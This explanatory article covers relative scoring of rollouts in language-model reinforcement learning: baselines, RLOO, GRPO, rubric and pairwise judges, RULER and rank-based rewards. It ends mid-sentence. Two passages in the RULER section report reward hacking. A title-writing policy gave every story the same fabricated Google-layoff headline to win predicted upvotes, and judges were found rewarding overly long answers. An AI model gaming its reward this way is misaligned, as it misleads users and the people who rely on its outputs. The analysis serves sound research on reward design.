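# Relative scoring of rollouts in reinforcement learning: judging several attempts at the same scenario against each other

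## How a group of rollouts becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. A program or another model scores each attempt, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many pipelines now use relative scoring, which means they sample several attempts at the same task and reward each by how it compares with the others. The comparison may be arithmetic on scores that a judge gave separately, or the judge may compare the attempts side by side.

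For example, a user might ask a trip-planning agent for four days in Lisbon for two people travelling from Paris, with a budget of 1,200 euros and a wheelchair-accessible hotel. The request and the tools the agent can call (flight search, hotel search and a map) make up the *scenario*. The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to everything the agent might write or do next. One complete attempt, from the first search to the finished itinerary, is a *rollout* (many papers say trajectory). Because the policy samples its words at random, ten rollouts of this scenario will give somewhat different itineraries. The rollouts that the trainer collects from one scenario in one training step form a *group* of size N.

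Each rollout then receives a *reward*, a single number. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by running unit tests or checking an answer against a key. Researchers call such rewards *verifiable*. A program could check the Lisbon budget but could hardly check whether the second day makes sense, so a second language model, the *judge*, reads the plan and returns a score between 0 and 1.

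### Why the update needs a baseline

Nearly all of these pipelines use policy-gradient methods. In essence, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the update to the parameters θ after a rollout y on a scenario x is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes this rollout more probable. The weight A sets the size and sign of the step, so a positive weight makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For an agent with tools, the log-probability covers only the tokens the policy wrote. The flight search's replies do not count as actions, as Sakib (2026) explains in *Luck Is Not Skill*.

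The simplest weight is the reward itself, which gives the correct gradient on average but makes individual updates very noisy. Suppose the policy had only two plans, one by train and one by plane, and chose each half the time. The train plan earns 0.9 and the plane plan 0.5, and the only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the train. When the policy samples the train, the update is 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.45. When it samples the plane, the update is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The average, +0.10, is the true gradient, and it raises the probability of choosing the train. But half of the individual updates point the wrong way, because any plan with a positive score is reinforced when it is sampled, even a mediocre one.

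Subtracting the average reward, 0.7, before multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 for the train and −0.2 × (−0.5) = +0.10 for the plane. The average update is unchanged, and the noise is gone. The number subtracted is the *baseline*, and the reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which takes the place of A. A real policy has a vast number of possible plans, so a good baseline reduces the variance without removing it. A bad baseline can increase the variance. With a baseline of 5, the two updates would be −2.05 and +2.25, which still average +0.10.

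That the average survives any constant is a matter of one line. The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to one whatever the parameters are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

A push of equal strength on every possible plan cancels out, because no policy can make all of its plans more likely at once. The baseline b may vary between scenarios, but it must not depend on the rollout whose reward it adjusts, because otherwise b could not be factored out of the expectation.

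One choice for b is a moving average of all past rewards, which takes little compute and was already used in the early literature on REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient estimator from 1992. But it ignores difficulty. If weekend trips to the next town usually score 0.9 and wheelchair-accessible tours of five countries usually score 0.3, a global average of 0.6 will reinforce almost everything the agent does on the first kind of request and discourage almost everything on the second. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on human feedback, instead learns a value model that predicts the reward to come. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, since the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

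### The other rollouts as the baseline

If the trainer samples several rollouts on the same request anyway, their average reward already says how hard the request is for the current policy. So each rollout can take the mean of the others as its baseline:

$$A_i \;=\; r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The policy samples the other rollouts independently of rollout i, so their mean reward can be treated as a constant with respect to i, and the proof above still holds. This mean is the leave-one-out baseline, and the method is called RLOO, for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out.

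Researchers scored samples against each other before the method was used on chatbots. Mnih and Rezende's *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016) computed a separate baseline for each sample from the remaining ones, and *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) used the name "leave-one-out". Language-model researchers usually cite a 2019 workshop paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* Kool and his colleagues trained a model on the travelling-salesman problem, predicting short tours through 20 points, and reported that using several samples per instance reached the same performance with less data. In a follow-up, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), they credit the mean-of-the-others baseline to Mnih and Rezende.

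In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied RLOO to training on human preferences. They argued that PPO is designed to control noisy gradients, which are mostly not a problem for a pretrained model. Such a model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible continuations, so its gradients are less noisy than in classical reinforcement learning. In their experiments, on Llama and Pythia models with one dialogue and one summarisation dataset, even the plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat PPO in every setting. The results suggested that the value model might be unnecessary, though they covered a narrow set of tasks.

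Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) appeared the same month, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO also throws out the value model. Its advantage is

$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the whole group and s its standard deviation. The trainers sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. The method then spread widely, helped by the success of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the same company trained with it.

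In its basic form GRPO gives one advantage to every token of a rollout. If the agent found the ideal hotel and then booked flights for the wrong week, the hotel search gets the same discouragement as the blunder. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewards for individual steps, which it normalised across all the steps in the group.)

A baseline must not depend on its own rollout, and the group mean includes r_i, but the effect is small. $r_i - \bar r$ equals the leave-one-out advantage times (N − 1)/N, so the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by 1/N, about 1.6% for a group of 64. Sakib points out that this argument does not cover the division by s, because s also depends on r_i and no constant factor can correct for that. The division is optional in practice. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops it on the ground that it gives extra weight to questions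 that are nearly always or nearly never solved.

### Three scores, worked through

Suppose the agent produces three Lisbon plans. The first has a direct flight and a step-free hotel within the budget, and the judge gives it 0.9. The second meets the conditions but involves two changes of plane and a long transfer, and it gets 0.5. The third goes over budget and puts the wheelchair user in a room up a flight of stairs, and it gets 0.1. Subtracting the mean score of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.4, 0 and −0.4. If these are also divided by the standard deviation, about 0.327, they become +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

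On another request, the three plans are almost equally good and score 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. The advantages are tiny without division, but dividing gives the same three numbers as for the earlier request.

| Scores | Leave-one-out | Minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | +0.6, 0, −0.6 | +0.4, 0, −0.4 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | +0.03, 0, −0.03 | +0.02, 0, −0.02 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
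| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Normalising any three evenly spaced scores gives −1.22, 0 and +1.22, however far apart they were. (Code that computes the standard deviation with N − 1 in the denominator gives −1, 0 and +1, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gap of 0.02, which may be only noise in the judge's scoring, therefore affects the update as much as the gap between a usable holiday and a ruined one.

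The policy learns nothing from the group in the last row of the table, so the computation spent on those rollouts is wasted. All three plans got the same score, which makes every advantage zero whether that score is 0, 0.5 or 1. (Implementations add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed on all eight rollouts in a group 43% of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains on mathematics with DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

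Grading errors and tool faults can also create differences within a group that don't reflect how well the model did. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeeded, but the grader wrongly fails one. Sakib calculates a normalised advantage of −2.47 for that rollout and +0.35 for each of the others, a difference due entirely to the grader's error. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of successes, about a third of all-correct groups of eight will contain a false difference like this. Similarly, when the hotel search times out in one Lisbon rollout and works in the other two, the advantages partly measure luck. Sakib tried to remove that luck by giving all rollouts in a group the same random faults. A small tool-using agent trained this way ended 5.1 percentage points better on average over three runs, though the experiment missed the criterion on learning speed that he had registered beforehand.

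### Comparison by the optimiser and comparison by the judge

The word "relative" in GRPO's name refers to arithmetic on the scores. In the Lisbon example, the judge could have scored each of the three plans in a separate call, without seeing the others, and the optimiser would then have subtracted the mean. Because GRPO compares only the plans' scores, if the judge gave 0.5 to two plans of quite different quality because both seemed "decent", subtracting the mean would not recover the difference.

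The alternative is to let the judge do the comparing. Shown the first and second plans together, it can notice that one found a direct flight and the other did not, a fault that is hard to spot in the second plan alone, since an itinerary with two changes looks perfectly reasonable until something better lies beside it. What the judge has in front of it when it forms its verdict gives the usual names:

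- In *pointwise scoring* the judge reads one rollout and gives it a score. The reward is that score.
- In *pairwise comparison* the judge reads two rollouts and either picks the better one or scores both together.
- In *listwise scoring* the judge reads the whole group at once and scores or ranks all its members.

The optimiser needs a number for each rollout, so pairwise verdicts have to be converted into scores. The usual score is the *win rate*, the share of a rollout's comparisons that it wins. If the first Lisbon plan beats both others and the second beats the third, the win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0. Alternatively, the judge can compare every rollout with an *anchor*, a reference itinerary that stays the same for the whole group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a typical pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to give a short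 explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and to disregard the order and length of the answers.

Many pipelines use both kinds of comparison at once. The judge compares the plans, and GRPO then normalises the resulting scores. Putting the win rates 1, 0.5 and 0 into the GRPO formula with division again gives +1.22, 0 and −1.22. But when the judge compares siblings, a plan's reward depends on which other plans the policy happened to produce. The proof that the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged then no longer applies, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows.

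The conventional reward model of training on human feedback is easy to misfile here. It learns from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the model fits a score r to each answer under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that answer i beats answer j as

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability that one answer beats another is the logistic function of the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 0.4 means about a 60% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match how often people chose each answer over the other. Some versions learn from rankings of several answers at once, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the same formula.

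The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every Lisbon plan but not to the Rome plans would change no predicted preference, so we can't tell from the data whether a Lisbon plan that scores 3 is better than a Rome plan that scores 2. Subtracting the group mean removes this arbitrary offset. *DeepSeekMath* makes a related argument for GRPO, that a group-relative advantage suits reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

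When scoring, however, such a reward model takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number, so by the definitions above it is a pointwise scorer, regardless of its training data. In a pipeline that combines it with GRPO, people have compared older answers and the optimiser compares scores, but no person or model reads two of the policy's current plans together.

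## The case for scoring each rollout on its own

When a program can check the result, comparing rollouts adds little. A unit test passes or fails a solution regardless of the other rollouts, and it takes almost no compute to run. A judge that read eight solutions side by side could at best match the test's results on correctness. GRPO also makes the scores relative afterwards by subtracting the group mean.

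Advocates of pointwise scoring want to keep scoring each rollout on its own for tasks that no program can check. The judge only has to rate one rollout at a time, because the optimiser compares the scores. The obvious weakness is that a model rating a Lisbon plan from 1 to 10 has no particular basis for choosing 7 over 6. A common remedy is to replace the overall rating with a list of smaller questions that have definite answers.

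### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one scenario, such as "the total is at most 1,200 euros" and "the hotel has step-free access". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r(x,y) \;=\; \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion and an answer key instead of a judge, this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

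One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. In training, the rubric's two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose) have a weight of 1.0 each, three important ones have 0.7 each, an optional one has 0.3 and a "pitfall" to avoid has 0.9, for a total of 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly to the patient's data and then recommends the full 780. If it passes only the criteria on the formula and the patient's data, it earns 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. A judge giving an overall impression might have given more credit for the correct arithmetic.

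Gunjal and her colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on direct 1–10 ratings scored 23.9%, and one trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. But reference answers may account for a good part of that gain, because the model that wrote the rubrics had seen them. A policy trained with a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%, and one trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which probably favours a policy trained with rubrics.

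The 35.9% came from a version in which the judge read all the criteria and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10. That version did better overall than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call potentially brittle. The rubric may therefore help mainly by telling the judge what to look for.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a further problem with adding up points. Two rollouts can pass different criteria and get the same reward, and fixed weights don't reflect how well a criterion separates the current rollouts. If every Lisbon plan is within budget, for example, the budget criterion adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. The paper's method still scores each rollout separately, but it infers a quality level from the whole pattern of passes and failures. It beat GRPO with summed points by an average of 1.7 points across four datasets.

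Comparisons can also help write the rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compares a rollout with a control response and extracts new criteria. The grader then applies the expanded rubric to each rollout alone.

### Scale's tool-use experiment

*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, describes training an agent on office tasks with a rubric reward. The agent used ticket systems, calendars, databases and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and software. The policy was Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 3,000 samples with LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

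One sample request is to find how the number of billing tickets changed between October and November 2025, when a certain commenter last logged in, and the average customer feedback rate. In the published rollout, the agent makes 14 tool calls. It looks up a billing ticket, the author of its first comment and that person's last login. Then it searches for the customer data in a stock-price tool, and finally it falsely claims that billing tickets fell by 100%.

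The reward for such a rollout takes three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, reads the tool calls and outputs and marks each item of the task's rubric as passed or failed.
2. The reward is the fraction of *essential* items passed. Three out of five gives 0.6.
3. GRPO compares the reward with those of the other rollouts in the group.

If four rollouts pass 3, 2, 2 and 1 of the five items, their rewards are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and subtracting the mean leaves +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. An all-or-nothing reward would have given all four a zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from them. Partial credit matters a great deal for a weak agent. Before training, the model passed only 7.7% of the tasks in MCP Atlas, the team's evaluation benchmark. At that rate, all eight rollouts in a group would fail at least 53% of the time.

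Training raised the agent's coverage on MCP Atlas from 23.5% to 30.4%. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the average credit for the factual claims that a correct final answer should contain, with half credit for a claim that the answer partly meets. The share of tasks that reached the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75 coverage rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The agent also learned to stop, whereas the untrained model often reached the step limit. It remained far below the frontier models that Bandi and colleagues tested, the best of which passed 82.2% of tasks.

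The experiment had no arm with a comparative judge, so it shows that pointwise rubric rewards work on long tool-use tasks, but not that they work better than showing the judge several rollouts at once. Dumitru and colleagues say that partial credit gave a much richer signal than a binary reward would have, but they give no results for a binary reward. Counting only the essential items may also have lowered their policy's performance. When Gunjal and colleagues cut their medical rubrics down to the essential criteria, the policy scored 34.9%, against 37.2% with the full set.

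### What a separate score is good for

Scoring rollouts separately takes one judge call per rollout if the judge reads the whole rubric at once. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), an expensive model writes the rubrics once, before training, and a cheaper judge applies them at every step. Even then, the judge calls take up most of the running time. Some pipelines, such as the one in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), make a separate call for each criterion, so 16 rollouts with 8 criteria each need 128 calls.

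But questions this narrow may not need a large judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used labels from GPT-4o to train a simple linear classifier that predicts the verdict on a criterion from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Used as the reward on science questions, this judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

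*RewardAnything* (2025) argues for listwise scoring but grants that the computation needed for pointwise scoring grows only in proportion to the size of the group. It also grants that pointwise scores vary widely, which gives reinforcement learning a strong signal. Other researchers, however, complain that judges keep their scores within a narrow range.

A separate score also doesn't depend on which sibling rollouts the policy produced, so the proof that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged still holds. The trainer can store the score with the rollout and reuse it, for example to pick out good rollouts for supervised training or, if the judge and rubric have stayed the same, to see whether the agent is better at Lisbon trips than it was a month ago. A win rate of 0.5 from last month means little unless we know which rollouts it was measured against.

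As Xie and colleagues note, we can turn rubric scores into a preference by comparing two responses' totals, but we can't tell from a preference alone which criteria either response met.

### Training the scorer on comparisons

A rubric makes the judge's score more concrete, but someone has to write it, and for many tasks the only data available are people's preferences between two responses. These are also cheaper to collect than numerical ratings. Training the scorer on comparisons and then using it on single rollouts is therefore one answer to the objection that isolated scores are arbitrary. Conventional reward models already work this way, but they return only a number. *IRPM* (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling; Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a judge that writes a critique and then gives a score from 0 to 10.

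In IRPM, reinforcement learning trains the judge itself, so the samples in a group are critiques with scores. Each training example has a prompt, a response that people chose and one that they rejected. The judge reads the chosen response alone and writes G critiques of it, typically four, which end in the scores $s^c_1, \dots, s^c_G$. It then does the same for the rejected response, giving $s^r_1, \dots, s^r_G$. In the version that worked best, each critique earns

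$$R^c_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^c_i > \bar s^{\,r} + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad R^r_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^r_j < \bar s^{\,c} - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar s^{\,c}$ and $\bar s^{\,r}$ are the mean scores of the two groups and δ is a margin.

Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, with a mean of 6.5, and the rejected response gets 7, 6, 5 and 4, with a mean of 5.5. With no margin, the critiques that gave the chosen response 8, 7 and 6 earn +1, and the one that gave it 5 earns −1. The critique that gave the rejected response 7 earns −1, and the other three earn +1. GRPO normalises the rewards within each group and makes the successful critiques more likely. For pairs that annotators marked "much better" rather than "better", the margin is 1, so the critique that gave the chosen response 6 would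 no longer earn +1.

The idea comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Because the judge's score varies from sample to sample, the probability that the chosen response wins becomes an average over all pairs of sampled scores:

$$\hat p \;=\; \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^c_i - s^r_j)}}$$

Song and colleagues also tried using each critique's share of this average directly as its reward, and training collapsed. That reward keeps growing as the gap between the scores widens, even after the order is right. They suspect that GRPO's normalisation widened the gap further, driving the scores to the extremes. The +1/−1 rule gives no extra reward once a score has cleared the margin. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same polarisation when they trained a judge of generated images, and adopted nearly the same rule.

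Training with IRPM on about 21,000 preference pairs raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge from 73.8% to 77.2%, averaged over four benchmarks that test whether a judge prefers the better response. Averaging eight scores per response raised it further to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison. Averaging helps partly by breaking ties, which fell from 8.2% of pairs with single scores to 0.47% with averages of eight. A pairwise judge trained on the same data was slightly more accurate than IRPM with single scores, so the pointwise format seems to reduce accuracy a little.

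IRPM worked well as a training reward. When Song and his colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0% on parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When they averaged four scores, accuracy rose to 56.6%, higher than with the pairwise judge RM-R1 at the same computational budget. In a separate timing test, computing the rewards took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1.

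The IRPM paper describes its scores as comparable across candidate sets, but its argument covers only responses to the same prompt. Adding one point to every Lisbon plan's score would not change any of the training rewards, as with a conventional reward model, so comparing stored scores across tasks is risky. Only the scoring guide in the judge's prompt, which describes, for example, what a score between 6 and 8 means, ties the numbers to a level of quality.

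### Robometer

A scorer can also learn from absolute labels and comparisons together. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that watches videos of robots and rewards them for progress on a task. Absolute labels are easy to get for a successful demonstration, where the frame halfway through gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. They are much harder to get for a failed attempt, since it isn't clear how much progress a robot has made when it carries a marker to the pen holder and drops it. But it is easy to tell that the failed attempt was worse than a successful one.

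Robometer therefore trains on both. It learns to predict the progress in each frame of a single video and whether the task is complete, and to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction. The pairs need no new human labels. Some pair a success with a failure, others use videos of two different tasks, and others take a successful video and play part of it backwards. The dataset has more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. The trained model needs only one video to supply rewards.

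The team tested how much the comparisons contributed by training without them. They measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using 976 new trajectories. Their metric was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54 even without any failed attempts in the training data, and to 0.64 when failed attempts were included.

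Robometer's rewards also helped a real robot arm, which improved from 20% to 85% success at putting a bowl on a table after about 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, a rival model trained on absolute progress scores, the arm reached 55%. The two reward models also differ in their training data, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the comparisons.

The progress labels give Robometer's scores a meaning that IRPM's comparisons can't supply, because a score of 0.5 means half the task is done, whatever the task. But the labels assume that a demonstration advances at a steady pace, and they need a task with a recognisable end. They wouldn't work for a holiday plan, because its quality can't be read from a frame number.

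## The case for showing one judge the whole group

A judge that reads the whole group at once can compare the rollouts directly, so it doesn't need a fixed standard for what a score of 0.7 means. In July 2025, the start-up OpenPipe released RULER (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards), a tool based on this idea for training agents on tasks with no ready-made reward function.

### How RULER scores a group

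The documentation, OpenPipe's *RULER*, describes a short procedure:

1. The policy makes N attempts at one scenario.
2. RULER finds the messages that all the rollouts have in common at the start, such as the system prompt, and removes the duplicates.
3. A judge reads all N rollouts in one call, together with a short rubric. The default rubric is meant to suit most tasks, but developers can write their own.
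4. The judge writes an explanation for each rollout and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for how well it achieved the goal.
5. GRPO uses the scores directly as rewards.

The judge relies on the agent's system prompt for a description of the task, so a vague prompt leads to vague judging. Any language model can be the judge. In OpenPipe's toy example, OpenAI's o3 scores three replies to a request for a joke about computers. It gives 0.9 to a joke about computers crashing parties, 0.5 to a weak one-word punchline, and 0.1 to a fact about why the sky is blue.

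A judge could easily have told those three apart one at a time, but seeing the group should help more when the rollouts are similar. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a 2026 paper on judges for open-ended tasks, describes a group of eight answers in which six score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, so GRPO gives the same advantage to six answers that may differ a good deal.

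### Scores, ranks and gaps

OpenPipe expects showing one judge the whole group to work partly because a language model can rank several solutions more easily than it can score each in isolation. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which builds rewards from contests between rollouts, likewise describes relative comparison as often more natural and reliable. Scoring the group in one call may also cancel some of the judge's errors, since subtracting the group mean removes any harshness that affects every rollout equally.

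The other reason is that GRPO normalises scores within each group, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. OpenPipe says that "only the relative rankings matter, not absolute values", but the gaps between scores also matter, and a ranking doesn't include them.

| Scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 |
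| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | +1.40, −0.56, −0.84 |

The plans are ranked the same way in every row, but GRPO has no effect on the middle plan in the first, reinforces it in the second and discourages it in the third. In the group of eight, the answer that scored 0.6 has an advantage of −0.28. If the judge had given the worst answer 0.5 instead of 0, the 0.6 answer would have had an advantage of −1.24, even though its own score and rank would be the same.

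So a RULER judge has to rank the rollouts and also decide how far apart they are, and the claim that ranking is easy doesn't cover the second task. *RecurSE* (2026) makes the same slip when it states that only the relative ranking determines the policy gradient, shortly after giving a formula that uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores themselves.

The gaps between scores can be useful. If two Lisbon plans are nearly equal and the third is much worse, the policy should probably learn to avoid the third before it learns to prefer the first to the second. But RULER doesn't convert scores to ranks, so a developer who trusts only the judge's ordering has to convert them before they reach GRPO.

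### What OpenPipe reported

Kyle Corbitt, one of OpenPipe's founders, announced RULER on Hacker News in *Show HN* (2025), with results on four production tasks. On all four, small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER and GRPO beat the best prompted frontier model of the time. On three, they also beat models trained with hand-written reward functions, though the documentation calls this lead slight, and the product page, W&B's *RULER*, says only that RULER matched or exceeded hand-written rewards on three tasks. A reader in the Hacker News thread asked why o3 did so much worse than Qwen on one of the tasks, a customer-support agent.

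The judge apparently doesn't have to be very strong. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why RL Won* (2025), Corbitt described a run in which Qwen 2.5 32B judged the rollouts of Qwen 2.5 14B. The trained agent beat every frontier model on its task, even though the judge was much weaker than those models. He said RULER had worked on basically everything the company had tried, including client projects, and called the problem of assigning rewards "fairly solved".

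These are the developer's own results, and the comparison with hand-written rewards depends on how carefully those rewards were written. The comparison also doesn't show whether the improvement came from seeing the whole group. Testing that would require training a second policy with the same judge and rubric but a separate call for each rollout. Scale's tool-use experiment had no comparative judge, and the RULER comparisons that Corbitt announced had no pointwise one.

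OpenPipe's tools have stayed in use since the cloud company CoreWeave bought the start-up in 2025. RULER is part of Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues' open-source library *Agent Reinforcement Trainer* (2025), which now offers an example that uses RULER rewards to train Qwen 3.6 27B to search emails. But by 2026 Corbitt was describing a less automatic process. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, he said that the first rubric for a judge is usually wrong. His team writes down what the customer wants, trains for 30 or 40 steps, shows the customer some outputs with high and low scores, and revises the rubric. This typically takes three to eight rounds. Sometimes the team finds that the judge rewards answers that are much too long.

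### Adding an independent reward

RULER lets developers combine the judge's scores with the result of a check done in code, such as one on the Lisbon budget. If a rollout already has a reward when RULER runs, RULER stores it as "independent_reward", and one line of code adds it back to the judge's score. Developers can also compute the extra reward and add it after RULER runs. GRPO then normalises the sums.

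Suppose the judge gives three plans 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but the first is over budget. If staying within budget adds 1 point, the totals are 0.9, 1.6 and 1.3, and the first plan comes last. If it adds only 0.2, the totals are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the first plan still ranks first and the policy learns to overspend. The judge's scores differ by at most 1 point, so when a check adds more than 1 point, a plan that passes it always outscores one that fails.

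If all three plans are over budget, the budget check has no effect on their relative scores, and neither does a rubric criterion that every plan passes. *Correct Is Not Enough* shows that when a judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, the update depends entirely on the other reward.

A developer can also use a check as a veto. Corbitt trained a model to write Hacker News titles, with a reward model that predicted upvotes. After about 100 steps, the policy had learned to give every story the same title, about Google laying off 75% of its workforce. He fixed this by adding a second judge that compared each title with its story and set the reward to zero if the story didn't support every claim in the title.

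### A trained ranker

A prompted judge needs no training data, and developers can redirect it by editing a sentence in the rubric. Developers can instead train a model solely to rank responses. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), at Tianjin University and the Chinese company Meituan, trained such a model in *From Absolute to Relative*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), gives GRPO a reward based on each response's rank.

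They objected to two kinds of ordinary scores. With pass-or-fail rewards, more and more groups become all correct or all wrong as the policy improves. In their GRPO runs, the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40%. Conventional reward models avoid this problem but have no upper limit on their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, and an occasional response gets an extreme score.

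For tasks without a checkable answer, RLRR uses the Pure Relative Reward (PRR),

$$r^{\text{PRR}}_i \;=\; \frac{k_{\max} - k_i}{k_{\max} - 1}$$

where $k_i$ is the response's rank, 1 being the best, and $k_{\max}$ is the lowest rank in the group. Suppose a reward model gives four essays 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 9.0. The outlier pulls the mean up to 3.15, so the second-best essay gets an advantage of −0.52 and GRPO discourages it. PRR replaces the scores with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the same essay gets +0.45. If the 9.0 was a fluke, ranking has repaired the damage. If the best essay really was far better than the rest, ranking has thrown that information away.

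Niu and colleagues argue that ranking makes training stable because rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. This bound matters less in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives the advantages a variance of one whatever the rewards were. Ranking does prevent one response from having a much larger advantage than the rest. In a group of eight, a single outlier can have an advantage of up to 2.65 without ranking, whereas the top of eight distinct ranks always gets 1.53.

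The ranks come from the Ranking Reward Model, a language model with a classification head that reads four responses together and outputs their order. For the maths experiments, it was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 25,000 training examples. The team built each training ranking as follows:

- Correct responses always rank above incorrect ones.
- Among responses that are all correct or all incorrect, a conventional reward model's scores usually decide the order.
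- If that reward model has scored an incorrect response above a correct one, the team discards its scores and asks a stronger language model for the ranking.

The ranker reads four responses at once, but much of its training data comes from a model that read them one at a time.

### Ranks on top of a correctness check

On maths problems, a program can already tell right answers from wrong ones, and RLRR uses the ranking mainly to separate answers with the same result. It first re-sorts the responses by correctness. Correct responses are then sorted by length, in steps of 2,048 tokens with the shorter ones first, and the ranker's order settles what remains. The Hybrid Relative Reward (HRR) adds a small bonus for rank to the correctness score $c_i$, which is 1 or 0:

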